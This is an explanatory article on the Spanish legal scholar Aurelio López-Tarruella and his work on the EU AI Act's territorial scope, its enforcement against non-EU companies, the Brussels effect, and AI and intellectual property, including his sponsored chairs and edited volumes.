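# Aurelio López-Tarruella on the EU AI Act and on AI and intellectual property

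## Who is Aurelio López-Tarruella, and what has he written and edited?

Aurelio López-Tarruella Martínez is professor of private international law at the University of Alicante, in Spain. Private international law determines which country's courts hear a private dispute with links to several countries, and which law those courts apply. Much of his work in the field concerns software licences, online services, intellectual property and data. Since 2023 he has also written on the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and especially on what it means for companies and governments outside Europe.

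### Career and posts

He took his doctorate at Alicante in 2004 with a thesis on international software contracts in the private international law of the European Community. His staff profile, the University of Alicante's *Aurelio Lopez-Tarruella Martinez*, names Manuel Desantes Real and Javier Carrascosa González as supervisors. Software is awkward for this branch of law because licensing a program to a customer in another country can involve several laws. One law usually governs the contract, but copyright in the program exists separately in each country where someone uses it.

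An older CV on the website of the University of Alicante shows a career mostly in intellectual property. He was a research fellow at the Intellectual Property Institute in Tokyo in the 2009 fiscal year and a visiting professor in Lima in 2012–2013, and he has taught internet law at Bocconi University in Milan since 2017. He also led a Spanish research project on international research and development contracts. The same CV dates three consultancies:

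- in 2011, for the European Commission, on an intellectual property chapter in a possible trade agreement with Vietnam;
- in 2015, for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), on a national strategy for Peru;
- in 2018, for the European Parliament and with Ana Ramalho, on how member states had implemented the directive on the copyright term.

None of the three was about AI. Stereopsia's speaker biography, *Aurelio Lopez-Arruella* (the heading misspells his name), lists the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) as another client but gives no date or subject for the work. It also lists him as vice-dean of postgraduate studies from 2016 to 2020.

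López-Tarruella Martínez signed his first article on the AI Act, *El futuro Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial y las relaciones con terceros Estados* (2023), as *profesor titular*, a tenured post below full professor. The University of Alicante promoted him the following year, and Spain's official gazette published the appointment on 18 October 2024 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Resolución de 4 de octubre de 2024, de la Universidad de Alicante*, 2024).

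He directs the *Global Innovation Law and Policy (GIP LAW)* research group at the University of Alicante, and Desantes, his former supervisor, is a member. The group's research lines include AI and blockchain in private international law, and the relationship between states and large technology companies. He also founded and runs LVCENTINVS, a blog on intellectual property and information technology law.

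### The two chairs and who pays for them

The kind of Spanish *cátedra* that López-Tarruella has directed is a sponsored programme of research and events, not a professorship. The first was the Ibero-American Chair on Digital Culture and Intellectual Property, which the Organisation of Ibero-American States for Education, Science and Culture (OEI, 2020) announced jointly with the university in October 2020. Its purpose is research and the exchange of good practice on digital culture and on copyright in digital settings. He directed it from 2020 to 2022, and an OEI (2021) seminar programme lists him as director. The association Adepi has supported the chair since 2022, according to the OEI's *Celebración Jornada Mundial de la PI 2023* (2023). By April 2024 he was an ordinary member of the chair. An OEI (2024) press release describes him as one and reports his explanation of the EU's copyright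 exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material.

The other programme is the Chair for the Responsible Development of the Metaverse (MetaverseUA Chair), which he directs. The chair uses a definition of the metaverse as a constant, immersive 3D world in which people interact through avatars. Meta, the owner of Facebook, sponsors the chair. The chair's *Meta reaches an agreement with the University of Alicante* (5 February 2023) places it within Meta's XR Programs and Research Fund and describes its purpose as independent academic research on ethical and legal questions such as digital identity and data protection. The announcement doesn't state the amount or duration of the funding. The chair also reports that Desantes presides over its scientific committee.

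The funding is relevant to his work on AI because Meta develops the Llama language models, and so has a direct interest in how far the AI Act applies to companies from outside Europe. His author note in the 2023 article mentions the directorship but not Meta. No evidence ties the sponsorship to any position he has taken, but a reader of that article would want to know about it.

### Books and edited volumes

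His best-documented edited book in English is *Google and the Law*, of which he was the sole editor. T.M.C. Asser Press published it in The Hague in early 2012, with Springer as distributor. According to Lopez-Tarruella (2012), Google had repeatedly been accused of acting outside the law with AdWords (its advertising service), Google Books and YouTube, and one main purpose of the book was to find out whether the accusations were well founded. The book has 403 pages and, according to Springer, thirteen chapters. It is about business models in the knowledge economy rather than AI, but one of the disputes it covers, over Google's copying of whole books to make them searchable, arose again when developers of language models copied books to train them.

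The University of Alicante's *Global Innovation Law and Policy (GIP LAW)* page lists a selection of his other titles. They include a Valencian-language textbook on international trade law with Carmen María García Mirete (2012), a manual of private international law (2016, and again in 2022) and *Propiedad intelectual e innovación basada en los datos* (Dykinson, 2021), his book on intellectual property and data. The list also includes a 2022 article on jurisdiction over parental responsibility, which falls on the family-law side of his field. A 2023 chapter is closer to his digital work and uses two examples to show the limits of conflict-of-laws rules for intellectual property in digital services.

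In 2026 López-Tarruella co-edited a collection entirely about AI with Raquel Evangelio Llorca, a civil lawyer at Alicante, and Gustavo Schötz. The collection, whose title translates as "Digital culture and artificial intelligence: challenges for intellectual property in Ibero-America", is a special issue of the Revista Iberoamericana de la Propiedad Intelectual. Universidad Austral in Argentina publishes the journal with La Sabana in Colombia and Panamericana in Mexico. The two Alicante chairs issued the call for papers in June 2025, so the Meta-backed programme helped to launch a volume that covers, among other topics, the use of protected works to train AI.

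The issue contains eleven articles by thirteen authors from Spain and eight Latin American countries. It starts with cultural policy and the legal protection of AI models themselves, including a comparison of how courts in five jurisdictions have weighed that protection against demands for algorithmic transparency. Two articles then cover the use of protected works as training material. The contributors disagree about authorship. Leonel Salazar Reyes-Zumeta considers a special right for AI-generated creations, while Fernando Ramos-Zaga concludes that they belong in the public domain. The remaining articles cover copyright registries, collecting societies, and the cloning of performers' voices and images.

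López-Tarruella co-wrote the issue's introduction but has no article of his own in it. In *Introducción*, Evangelio Llorca, López-Tarruella Martínez and Schötz (2026) doubt that the discussions WIPO opened in 2019 will end in a treaty. WIPO concluded its "internet treaties" in the 1990s, but they argue that geopolitics now stands in the way, as does the split between countries that put innovation first and countries that put creators first. Courts and registration offices are therefore doing most of the adapting, country by country. The editors see this as a typical problem of private international law. Copyright applies territory by territory, both to the works that go into a model and to its output, while digital use is worldwide. Without harmonisation, they write, any regulation has only partial validity and "limping" effect, a legal term for a situation that one country recognises and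 another does not. They propose only shared principles for the region, if binding instruments prove out of reach.

### What private international law asks

Suppose a company in Texas sells a program that ranks job applicants. A recruitment agency in Valencia uses it under a contract that specifies Texas law, and an applicant who lives in Spain believes the program rejected her unfairly. Which country's courts can hear her claim, and which country's law will they apply? If a Spanish court orders the Texan company to pay, will a Texas court enforce the judgment?

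A conflict rule determines the applicable law through a connecting factor, which is a fact that ties the situation to one legal system. Under EU law, if the parties to a contract for services have not chosen a law, the law of the country where the supplier habitually resides normally applies. For damage outside a contract, the connecting factor is generally the place where the damage occurs. For copyright infringement, it is the country for which the owner claims protection, so a single act of copying online can involve many laws.

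Rules of this sort are multilateral, since they may lead to the law of any country. A unilateral rule only determines when the lawmaker's own law applies. López-Tarruella Martínez notes that Article 2(1) of the draft AI Act looks at first reading like a unilateral rule, a concept for which he cites his former supervisor Carrascosa, among others. He then argues that the provision works differently for businesses, public authorities and courts. He traces its connecting factors to two older doctrines, effects on the market in competition law and "directed activities" in consumer contracts. He had already written a study of directed activities, the test of whether a trader aimed its business at the consumer's country.

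Overriding mandatory provisions, in Spanish *leyes de policía*, are rules that apply whichever law the conflict rule designates. The EU's Rome I Regulation, on the law applicable to contracts, defines them as provisions a country regards as so crucial for safeguarding its public interests that they apply to any situation within their scope. The EU's Court of Justice followed a similar logic in *Ingmar*, a well-known case from 2000. A British company had worked as commercial agent for a Californian one, and their contract provided for Californian law. The court held that, despite this choice, the agent could rely on EU rules on payment at the end of the contract because it had carried on its activity in a member state.

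### Operators and risk tiers in the AI Act

The Act imposes duties on "operators", and most of these duties depend on which kind of operator a company is. In the example, the Texan company is the provider because it developed the system and markets it under its own name. It would still be the provider if it had paid someone else to develop the system. The Valencian agency is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. A person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer.

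The supply chain includes other roles. An importer is established in the EU and places on the market a system that carries the name of someone outside the EU. A distributor passes a system on without being its provider or importer. An authorised representative in the EU holds a written mandate to carry out a provider's duties. Roles can also change. If the agency put its own name on the Texan program or substantially modified it, the Act would treat the agency as the provider of a high-risk system.

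This vocabulary comes from product-safety law, and Almada (2025) places the Act within that framework in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*. The Act's basic principle is that the higher the risk of harm to society, the stricter the rules, according to a Council of the EU statement reproduced in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*. News sites such as 150sec usually describe four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

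| Level | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them worse in unrelated settings | Ban |
| High | Ranking job applicants, as in the Texan program | Duties on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight, with a conformity assessment before sale |
| Limited | A customer-service chatbot | People must know that they are dealing with a machine |
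| Minimal | A spam filter | Largely free of duties |

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* describes the Act as regulating concrete uses according to their expected risk, rather than the technology itself. That description fits the table, but not the whole Act. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Their providers have duties even before anyone has decided how the models will be used. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

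### His writings on AI, in order

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models and called deployers "users". An objection he made to the draft may not apply to the adopted law, so the date of each text matters.

On the 2021 draft:

- June 2023: *El futuro Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial y las relaciones con terceros Estados*, on the Act's territorial scope, its enforcement abroad and its influence on other countries. He worked from the Commission's proposal, the Council's position of November 2022 and the compromise text of the Parliament's committees. The journal accepted the final version on 17 May 2023, before the full Parliament had voted.

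On the adopted Act:

- 2025: López-Tarruella Martínez (2025), in *Claroscuros del “efecto Bruselas” del Reglamento de inteligencia artificial*, returns to the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules abroad. He treats separately the spread through companies' own choices and the spread through foreign legislation.

On intellectual property, with no direct tie to either version:

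- 2021: *Propiedad intelectual e innovación basada en los datos*, the book on data.
- 2026: the introduction to the special issue on AI and culture, with Evangelio Llorca and Schötz.

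## Which companies outside the EU must obey the AI Act, and can it be enforced against them?

A company outside the EU must obey the AI Act if it places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or if someone uses the output of its AI system in the EU. Both rules are in Article 2(1), and most of López-Tarruella Martínez's June 2023 article is about the draft of that provision. He accepts that the Act should bind foreign companies, but he objects that the draft also covered companies with almost no link to Europe, and that authorities had few means of enforcing it against a company with no presence in the EU.

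### Three functions of Article 2(1)

People in Europe can reach almost any online AI service, so developers outside the EU need to know before they act whether accessibility alone brings them under the Act. López-Tarruella Martínez says it does not, because Article 2(1) requires a closer link to the EU.

The same provision determines whether the authorities that supervise the Act have power over a case with foreign elements. The EU's ordinary rules on jurisdiction, in the Brussels I Regulation, concern courts in civil and commercial cases. An administrative authority can apply only its own law, so any authority with power over a case applies the AI Act. The provision gives this power to the EU's authorities as a whole but doesn't determine which of them, such as the Spanish or the French one, handles a case. The European Parliament's committees proposed that people could complain where they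 live, where they work or where the infringement happened. Article 85 of the adopted Act contains a right to complain, which the Commission's draft lacked, but not that list of places.

Civil courts also use Article 2(1), to decide when the AI Act overrides foreign law. Suppose the Valencian agency from the earlier example sues the Texan provider because the hiring program lacks documentation that the Act requires. The contract specifies Texas law, which the court would normally apply under the Rome I Regulation. López-Tarruella Martínez has no doubt that the Act is an overriding mandatory provision, given its aims of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The court must therefore apply the Act in preference to Texas law, under Article 9 of Rome I. Article 16 of the Rome II Regulation has the same effect in non-contractual claims for damage.

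De Miguel Asensio, professor of private international law at the Complutense University of Madrid, reaches the same conclusion about the adopted Act in *Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689 de Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho Internacional Privado* (2025), and cites the 2023 article in support. However, Rome I defines overriding provisions individually, so a court could accept that the Act's bans override foreign law but hesitate to say the same of a duty to register a system.

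### Lutzi's case for a conflict-of-laws rule

Tobias Lutzi, a private law scholar at the University of Augsburg, thinks provisions of this type do too little. In *The DSA/DMA Package and the Conflict of Laws* (2023), he criticises two related EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Both define their territorial scope by the market a company serves, and leave other cross-border questions to the general rules of private international law. For example, the Digital Services Act has rules on "illegal" content, but whether a post is illegal can depend on national law, and the Act has no rule for choosing which country's law applies.

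The general rules often make several national laws apply at once, and Lutzi fears that this overlap undermines the legislation's aims. His example is the EU's directive on copyright in the digital single market. Member states settled some of its most disputed questions in their own ways, and applying another country's law at the same time can upset each settlement. According to López-Tarruella Martínez, Lutzi proposes adding a multilateral conflict rule to the two acts.

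López-Tarruella Martínez replies that courts have always had to consider overriding provisions alongside ordinary conflict rules. If one digital law had its own conflict rule, the others would need one too. Lawyers would then have to work out for each law when the general rules apply and when the special ones do. He expects this to complicate cross-border cases.

The reply is stronger for the AI Act than for the laws Lutzi was discussing, because the Act mostly sets its own standards, but it is weaker for damages. De Miguel Asensio points out that the Act gives no right to compensation and that the Commission has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability. A court can take the standard of conduct from the Act, but it must take the rules on compensation from the national law that Rome II designates. If a hiring program wrongly rejects applicants in five countries, five national laws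 could apply, the kind of overlap Lutzi complains about.

### The connecting factors in the draft and in the adopted Act

The Commission's draft had three connecting factors. The legislators kept all three, with some changes.

| Point | Draft of 2021 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, wherever they are established | The same, plus providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market |
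| (b) | Users located in the EU | Deployers established or located in the EU |
| (c) | Providers and users located in a third country, if the system's output is used in the EU | Providers and deployers established or located in a third country, on the same condition |

The current text, reproduced in *Article 2 Scope*, also lists importers and distributors, certain product manufacturers, authorised representatives, and affected persons located in the EU. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change Article 2(1).

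López-Tarruella Martínez approves of point (a), which he traces to the "directed activities" test. The EU's Court of Justice developed this test for online consumer contracts in *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof* (2010). A trader doesn't come under another country's protective rules merely because consumers there can open its website. There must be signs that the trader meant to do business there, such as prices in a foreign currency or a telephone number with an international code. A company that places an AI system on the EU market has made a comparable choice, so it can foresee that EU law will apply.

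### Why he accepts extraterritorial application

Some critics, among them the Australia-based scholar Dan Svantesson, objected that the draft Act applied extraterritorially. López-Tarruella Martínez finds the objection hard to sustain if it only means that the Act binds companies established outside the EU. He takes two reasons from the draft's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles). People in the EU would lose much of their protection if a provider could avoid the Act by having its headquarters abroad. Foreign companies would also gain a considerable competitive advantage if only European ones had to pay for compliance.

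He also rejects the argument that wide territorial scope stops European companies from moving abroad to escape the Act. Supporters of this argument reason that a company would gain nothing by moving, since the Act would still apply whenever it sold in the EU. He replies that companies may instead give up on AI because compliance costs too much, or move both development and sales to other countries. Europe would then lose the companies and the products that other European businesses could have used.

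This shows only that the deterrent is incomplete, because a company that wants to keep its European customers still gains little by moving. Later in the same article, discussing the "Brussels effect", he accepts that very few foreign companies trading internationally can do without the EU market. If so, few European companies are likely to abandon it either.

### The professional on a trip to Europe

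His first example concerns point (b). A professional who lives outside the EU visits on holiday or for work and, while there, uses an AI system for an activity that will have effects only outside the EU. She could be a recruiter from Bogotá who uses the system in a hotel room in Alicante to rank applicants for a job in Colombia. The draft would apply to her because she is located in the EU. López-Tarruella Martínez proposed limiting point (b) to users who are established or habitually resident in the EU.

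The legislators added establishment, but only as an alternative to location, so the wording still covers the recruiter. De Miguel Asensio also has doubts about applying the Act to every deployer in the EU without qualification, partly because of the effect on European competitiveness. He finds it unusual that Article 2(1) mentions affected persons, since the Act protects them and doesn't require them to comply. In his view, the mention supports applying the Act only where an activity has significant effects on people in the EU. A court that followed him could exclude the recruiter, but it would have to read a condition into point (b) that isn't there.

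Point (b) also treats European users more strictly than European providers. A company in Alicante that uses AI to serve only foreign clients falls under the Act, while another that sells AI systems only abroad does not. The Parliament's committees wanted to stop European providers from exporting the systems that the Act bans. López-Tarruella Martínez objected that this would hamper European providers abroad and still treat users and providers differently. Article 2(1) as adopted has no such export ban, so the difference he criticised remains.

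### The US provider and the Canadian recruiter

His second example tests point (c). A US company sells an AI system to a Canadian company, which uses it to select staff for clients worldwide, including some in the EU. Because the output reaches the EU, both companies fall under the draft and risk penalties. He thinks this is right for the Canadian company, because it directs its services to the EU. But the US company doesn't direct its services there, and it couldn't foresee what its customer would do. To be safe, it would have to check whether any of its customers works for European businesses, a burden he calls clearly disproportionate.

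Point (c) is meant to prevent evasion. The European Commission's Recital 22 describes a business in the EU that contracts services to an operator in a third country, which runs a high-risk system there and sends back the output. The Canadian recruiter fits this description well. The US company is a supplier one step further back, which the recital's example doesn't mention.

One negotiating draft of Article 2(1)(c) covered output that "is intended to be used" in the EU. López-Tarruella Martínez thought this wording would seem to widen the Act's scope but would have little practical effect, because companies normally have to comply before anyone uses a system. The final version requires actual use, but recital 22 refers to output intended for use in the EU. De Miguel Asensio welcomes the recital because it supports a narrow reading that would protect a provider who could not foresee that the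 output would be used in the EU.

De Miguel Asensio has the stronger argument here, at least if only the provider's intention matters. The Act would then not apply to the US company, which is the result López-Tarruella Martínez wanted. But the wording doesn't specify whose intention counts. If the Canadian company's plans are enough, the recital doesn't protect its supplier. A recital also can't override the article it explains, so the Act may still apply to the US company.

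Point (c) has another odd result because it covers only providers in third countries. On a literal reading, a provider in Madrid that sold the same system only to the Canadian company would fall outside both points (a) and (c), while point (c) would cover its US competitor.

### Would his redraft work?

López-Tarruella Martínez proposed deleting point (c) and rewriting point (b). The Act would then apply to anyone who uses an AI system, wherever they live or are established, if the system's output is used in the EU. Point (a) would still cover providers that sell in the EU.

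Both of his examples have the outcome he wants. The Act does not apply to the visiting professional because nobody uses her output in the EU. It covers the Canadian company but not the US company, because the US company never placed its system on the EU market. European users who serve only foreign clients would also fall outside the Act, which removes much of the unequal treatment.

The redraft leaves a gap, though. Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. If the US company is outside the Act, the Canadian one has only a user's lighter duties, and nobody has to build or test the system to the Act's standards, even though the system would help decide who gets a job in the EU. The gap is wider if the Canadian company develops the program itself and runs it in Toronto. It is then both provider and user, but the redraft would free it from all of a provider's duties because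 it hasn't put the system into service in the EU. European companies could avoid much of the Act by outsourcing, which point (c) was meant to prevent.

De Miguel Asensio suggests a narrower solution that doesn't require redrafting the Act. If a foreign operator offers AI services for use in the EU, the law should treat it like a company that places a system on the EU market. If isolated customers bring the output into the EU and the provider couldn't foresee this, the customers should be subject to the Act, but applying all of it to the provider may be excessive. Under this approach, the Toronto recruiter that developed its own system would have a provider's duties, while the unsuspecting US supplier would not. Foreseeability would be hard to prove, however, because a provider has an incentive not to find out where its customers work.

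### Why fines are hard to collect abroad

The Act is easier to enforce when a European importer or distributor sells the foreign system. Both must check that a high-risk system complies, so an authority can take action against them. López-Tarruella Martínez is more concerned about providers that supply systems online without an intermediary and foreign users that serve European clients remotely.

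A national authority's orders have effect only in its own country, although authorities in other member states can adopt the same measures. If a company outside the EU ignores them, the authority can't simply ask a foreign court to collect the fine, because treaties on foreign judgments cover court decisions in civil and commercial cases, and a fine from a market surveillance authority is an administrative measure. López-Tarruella takes up a warning that Svantesson gave about the EU's data protection law. When a law covers so many companies, authorities can't pursue them all, so they enforce it selectively, and this damages the EU's legitimacy abroad. De Miguel Asensio likewise refers to many years of poor enforcement of EU digital rules against operators from outside the EU.

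Enforcement is easier against large technology companies that have subsidiaries, bank accounts and many customers in the EU. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council strengthened enforcement against some of them. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now has exclusive power over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can impose fines, as well as periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day. Its officials may enter business premises only in the EU.

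### The authorised representative

The Act addresses the difficulty of enforcing its rules against companies outside the EU mainly through the foreign provider's authorised representative in the EU. According to Recital 82, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82*, someone in the EU should always be able to give authorities the necessary information about a system's compliance. López-Tarruella Martínez thought a representative could make compliance easier but would not ensure that penalties were paid. He saw three weaknesses in the draft.

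- **No liability.** The draft didn't make representatives answerable for infringements, so authorities couldn't penalise them. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, allows authorities to hold a representative liable.
- **No lasting link.** A provider could pass its conformity assessment without a representative, or appoint one and withdraw the mandate afterwards. A fine for this would be as hard to collect abroad as any other.
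- **No duty for users.** Only providers had to appoint a representative.

The adopted Act partly addresses the first criticism, since representatives themselves may now face fines (Friedl, 2025). But these fines punish breaches of a representative's own duties and don't make it pay the provider's fine.

The second criticism still has merit. According to Friedl, a provider that fails to appoint a representative risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and authorities must eventually restrict or ban the system if the failure continues. The ban is the more useful threat because it takes effect inside the EU. But a representative must end the mandate if the provider is infringing the Act, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) points out, and must tell the authority why. This warns the authority, but it also leaves it without a contact in the EU just when a dispute begins.

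The legislators did nothing about the third weakness. Article 22 still applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so the Canadian recruiter would not need a representative if it only used the US system. They did add Article 54, which requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint one.

### Blocking access

If a company won't comply and an authority can't collect the fine, the authority can still try to keep the system out of the EU. The draft let authorities take "appropriate" measures to prohibit or restrict a system on their market. López-Tarruella Martínez argues that these must include orders to internet companies to block access from the EU to a system on foreign servers. He criticises the draft for not regulating these orders in more detail. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance mentions such orders, but only for serious risks that an authority can't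 eliminate by other effective means.

De Miguel Asensio also considers blocking an especially suitable measure online. He would allow it even against a provider for whom applying the whole Act would be excessive. Its legal basis would then be other EU and national rules, and it would have strict territorial limits. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office the powers in the market surveillance regulation, including blocking, for the systems it supervises.

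Blocking works for a chatbot or an app that people open in a browser, but it does little in the Canadian example. The European client never opens the hiring system and may receive only a list of names by email, so there is no interface to block. Point (c), the connecting factor with the widest scope, is therefore also the hardest to enforce.

### What authorities can enforce in late 2026

The high-risk rules won't apply to a case like the Canadian example for another year. The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. They also postponed the duty to appoint a representative under Article 22 to the same dates. The duties for providers of general-purpose models, including the duty to appoint a representative under Article 54, have applied since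 August 2025.

The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025. A further ban on systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems designed to produce such images, and systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. If an app like this operated from outside the EU and had no importer or subsidiary in the EU, it would present the enforcement problem that López-Tarruella Martínez described in 2023. But unlike the Canadian recruiter's list of names, the app would have an interface that an authority could order internet companies to block.

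## Does the Act's risk-based design serve Europe, and will other countries copy it?

Anu Bradford, the law professor at Columbia University who introduced the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article, distinguishes two forms of it. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules everywhere because making one product for all markets costs less than making several. In the de jure form, foreign legislators adopt similar laws. In 2023 López-Tarruella Martínez thought the AI Act was very likely to have a Brussels effect, above all on companies. By 2025 he considered its influence on foreign legislation very limited, and he doubted that companies would always accept strict rules to sell in Europe.

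### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford holds that the effect depends on five conditions. López-Tarruella Martínez argued in 2023 that the draft AI Act met them all.

| Condition | His reasoning about the draft |
|---|---|
| A large market | The gains from selling in the EU outweigh even high compliance costs |
| Capacity to regulate | EU institutions control access to the market, and authorities can impose penalties |
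| Strict rules | The EU regulates as a precaution, before anyone can quantify a risk, and its consumers can afford the higher prices |
| A target that can't move | A company can escape EU company law by moving its headquarters, but European customers won't go abroad en masse to buy AI |
| An activity that can't be divided | Designing one system for the EU and others for the rest of the world would cost too much |

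The last condition is the most doubtful. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, point out that when the EU bans a system, a company can keep selling it wherever it remains legal. Systems made to order, such as those for public authorities, already differ from customer to customer. The condition fits general-purpose models better, because few companies can afford to train them and many smaller ones build on those models. Even then, a developer can use the same model everywhere and switch off a feature for European users.

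### Why he had reservations

López-Tarruella Martínez doubted that the Brussels effect would help European exporters much. Its supporters expect exporters to benefit because they would already comply with similar laws abroad. He thought foreign legislators were unlikely to adopt exactly the same standards, and that even exact copies could create more work for exporters. If Chile, Japan and Canada all copied the Act, a company in Alicante might have to register its system in three more databases and appoint three more representatives.

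He also expected strict rules to raise costs, especially for small and medium-sized companies, and thought consumers would pay part of those costs. He accepted that AI needed regulation to protect safety and fundamental rights, but he agreed with critics that only three articles of the draft promoted innovation.

Finally, he objected on political grounds that a foreign parliament may copy EU rules because its own multinationals want local competitors to bear the same costs, rather than because it thinks the rules are right. He thought this could conflict with Europe's democratic values. The objection is weaker than he suggests, since companies lobby for all kinds of laws and a parliament can refuse to pass them.

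He argued in the same article that the spread of European values was an involuntary by-product of regulating the EU's own market. The draft's recitals showed no aim of spreading those values, and the draft didn't bind European companies that operated only abroad. In 2025, López-Tarruella Martínez wrote that the EU institutions openly wanted the Act to become the global standard. The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one concerns the draft's text and the later one concerns the institutions' politics, but the later statement makes it hard to keep calling the effect involuntary.

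### Agreements instead of market pressure

López-Tarruella Martínez wanted the EU to spread its standards through international agreements. He expected little from the World Trade Organization or the United Nations, which lacked the consensus for general negotiations on AI. Bilateral deals seemed more promising to him. The EU could add provisions on AI to its trade agreements, which increasingly cover digital trade.

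It could also adapt a mechanism from data protection law. The European Commission can decide that another country protects personal data adequately, and companies may then send data there more freely. For AI, López-Tarruella Martínez suggested that the EU accept foreign authorisations or conformity assessments as sufficient for entry to its market. In return, the other country would align its law with European standards and supervise its own providers. The Texan hiring program from the earlier example could then enter the EU based on an American assessment.

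This is less consensual than he suggests, because an adequacy decision is a unilateral act of the Commission, and a footnote in the same article describes such decisions as obliging other countries to adapt their laws. The practical gain would also be small for many high-risk systems. A provider of recruitment software, for example, normally assesses its own compliance, so there would be no foreign certificate to recognise. The adopted Act takes up only a little of his idea, in a recital that invites the Commission to explore mutual recognition agreements.

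The most advanced multilateral AI project in 2023 was at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Its framework convention on AI opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. López-Tarruella Martínez credits the convention with consolidating a common definition of an AI system and going further than earlier international texts. But he finds its rules minimal and unclear, and he criticises Article 3(1)(b) for letting countries exclude the private sector. The exclusion is narrower than he implies, because a country that uses it must still address private-sector risks by other means.

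López-Tarruella regretted that the convention exported so little of the AI Act. Almada and Radu feared instead that keeping the convention compatible with the Act, as the EU's negotiators were supposed to do, would spread the Act's weaknesses on fundamental rights.

### Where the Act is strict and where it isn't

Gardeñes Santiago (2025), in *Algunas cuestiones de aplicabilidad territorial del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689*, describes López-Tarruella Martínez's 2025 article as much more cautious than the somewhat triumphalist earlier debate, mainly because the Act isn't the strictest law on everything it covers. It is strict about banned practices, high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk. For most other systems it only encourages voluntary codes of conduct, though it imposes transparency duties in some cases.

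A company that complies with the Act may therefore still break the law elsewhere. López-Tarruella Martínez takes this point from Almada and Radu, who note that some jurisdictions have proposed stricter rules for online recommender systems. China has had specific rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022. A video app that satisfies the AI Act would have to meet those rules separately, so its developer has no reason to treat the Act as a worldwide standard.

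He reports Bradford's answer, from her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, that once a company has paid to make a system reliable enough for Europe, it makes little sense to develop a less reliable one for other markets. This is plausible for the accuracy of a medical system, but less so for paperwork such as registration, which a company can confine to Europe at little cost.

### Products withheld from Europe

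López-Tarruella Martínez also questions whether technology companies need the EU market. In December 2024 OpenAI launched its text-to-video model Sora, but not in the EU. Apple was holding back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, and he lists Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama as earlier cases. He thinks these companies could afford to comply but feared the fines, which under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Having warned in 2023 that Europeans would pay more for technology, he now warned that they might not get it at all.

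Most of the delays were short. OpenAI opened Sora to users in the EU at the end of February 2025, and Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones a month later. Meta withheld its multimodal models for longer. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, doesn't let people or companies based in the EU use the multimodal models directly, although Europeans may use products that others build with them.

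He acknowledges that the AI Act was not the only cause either. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. OpenAI also left the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where the AI Act is not law, out of Sora's launch.

These cases weaken Bradford's condition of indivisibility more than her argument about market size. OpenAI and Apple came back, as one would expect if the European market is too valuable to abandon. But they kept serving the rest of the world in the meantime, so a company can treat Europe separately when it wants to.

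### What other countries adopted

López-Tarruella Martínez writes that all jurisdictions seem to classify AI by risk, but that the technologically advanced ones mostly chose voluntary or sector-specific measures. He names Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and concludes that the de jure Brussels effect is "for now, very limited". The shared classification is weak evidence of European influence, because Canada already had rules in 2019 that graded its federal government's automated decisions by impact, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

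Anda Bologa reaches a similar conclusion in *Burying the Brussels Effect*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank. Her most instructive case is South Korea, whose AI Basic Act uses the European vocabulary of risk and transparency. Developers of "high-impact" systems must file a risk review, but outside certification is voluntary. The law has no bans like those in the EU AI Act, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000. It was passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026.

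Other countries moved in different directions:

- **Japan** passed a law to promote AI in May 2025. It has no fines for companies that ignore it.
- **Canada** had a bill modelled partly on the European approach, which lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.
- **Brazil** came closer to the Act with a bill that sorts systems into excessive, high and lower risk. The Senate approved it in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house, but Bologa reports that pressure from industry had already weakened some of the high-risk rules.
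- **Peru** has two AI laws that follow the European model, though analysts doubt that it can enforce them.
- **Switzerland** chose targeted changes to existing laws in order to apply the Council of Europe convention.

In late 2023, Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin predicted that the Act would not trigger a Brussels effect. According to CEPA, he blames the Act's complexity. It combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes, and even EU lawyers struggle with the resulting "patchwork". South Korea's legislators adopted the risk categories but left out most of the European procedure, which fits his explanation.

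Crum (2025), a political scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, doubts that the Brussels effect is the right model for the Act's external impact and thinks "experimentalist governance" describes it better. In that model, governments try out provisional rules and revise them as they learn from each other. South Korea's law would then count as a result of European influence, even though it is a poor copy of the Act.

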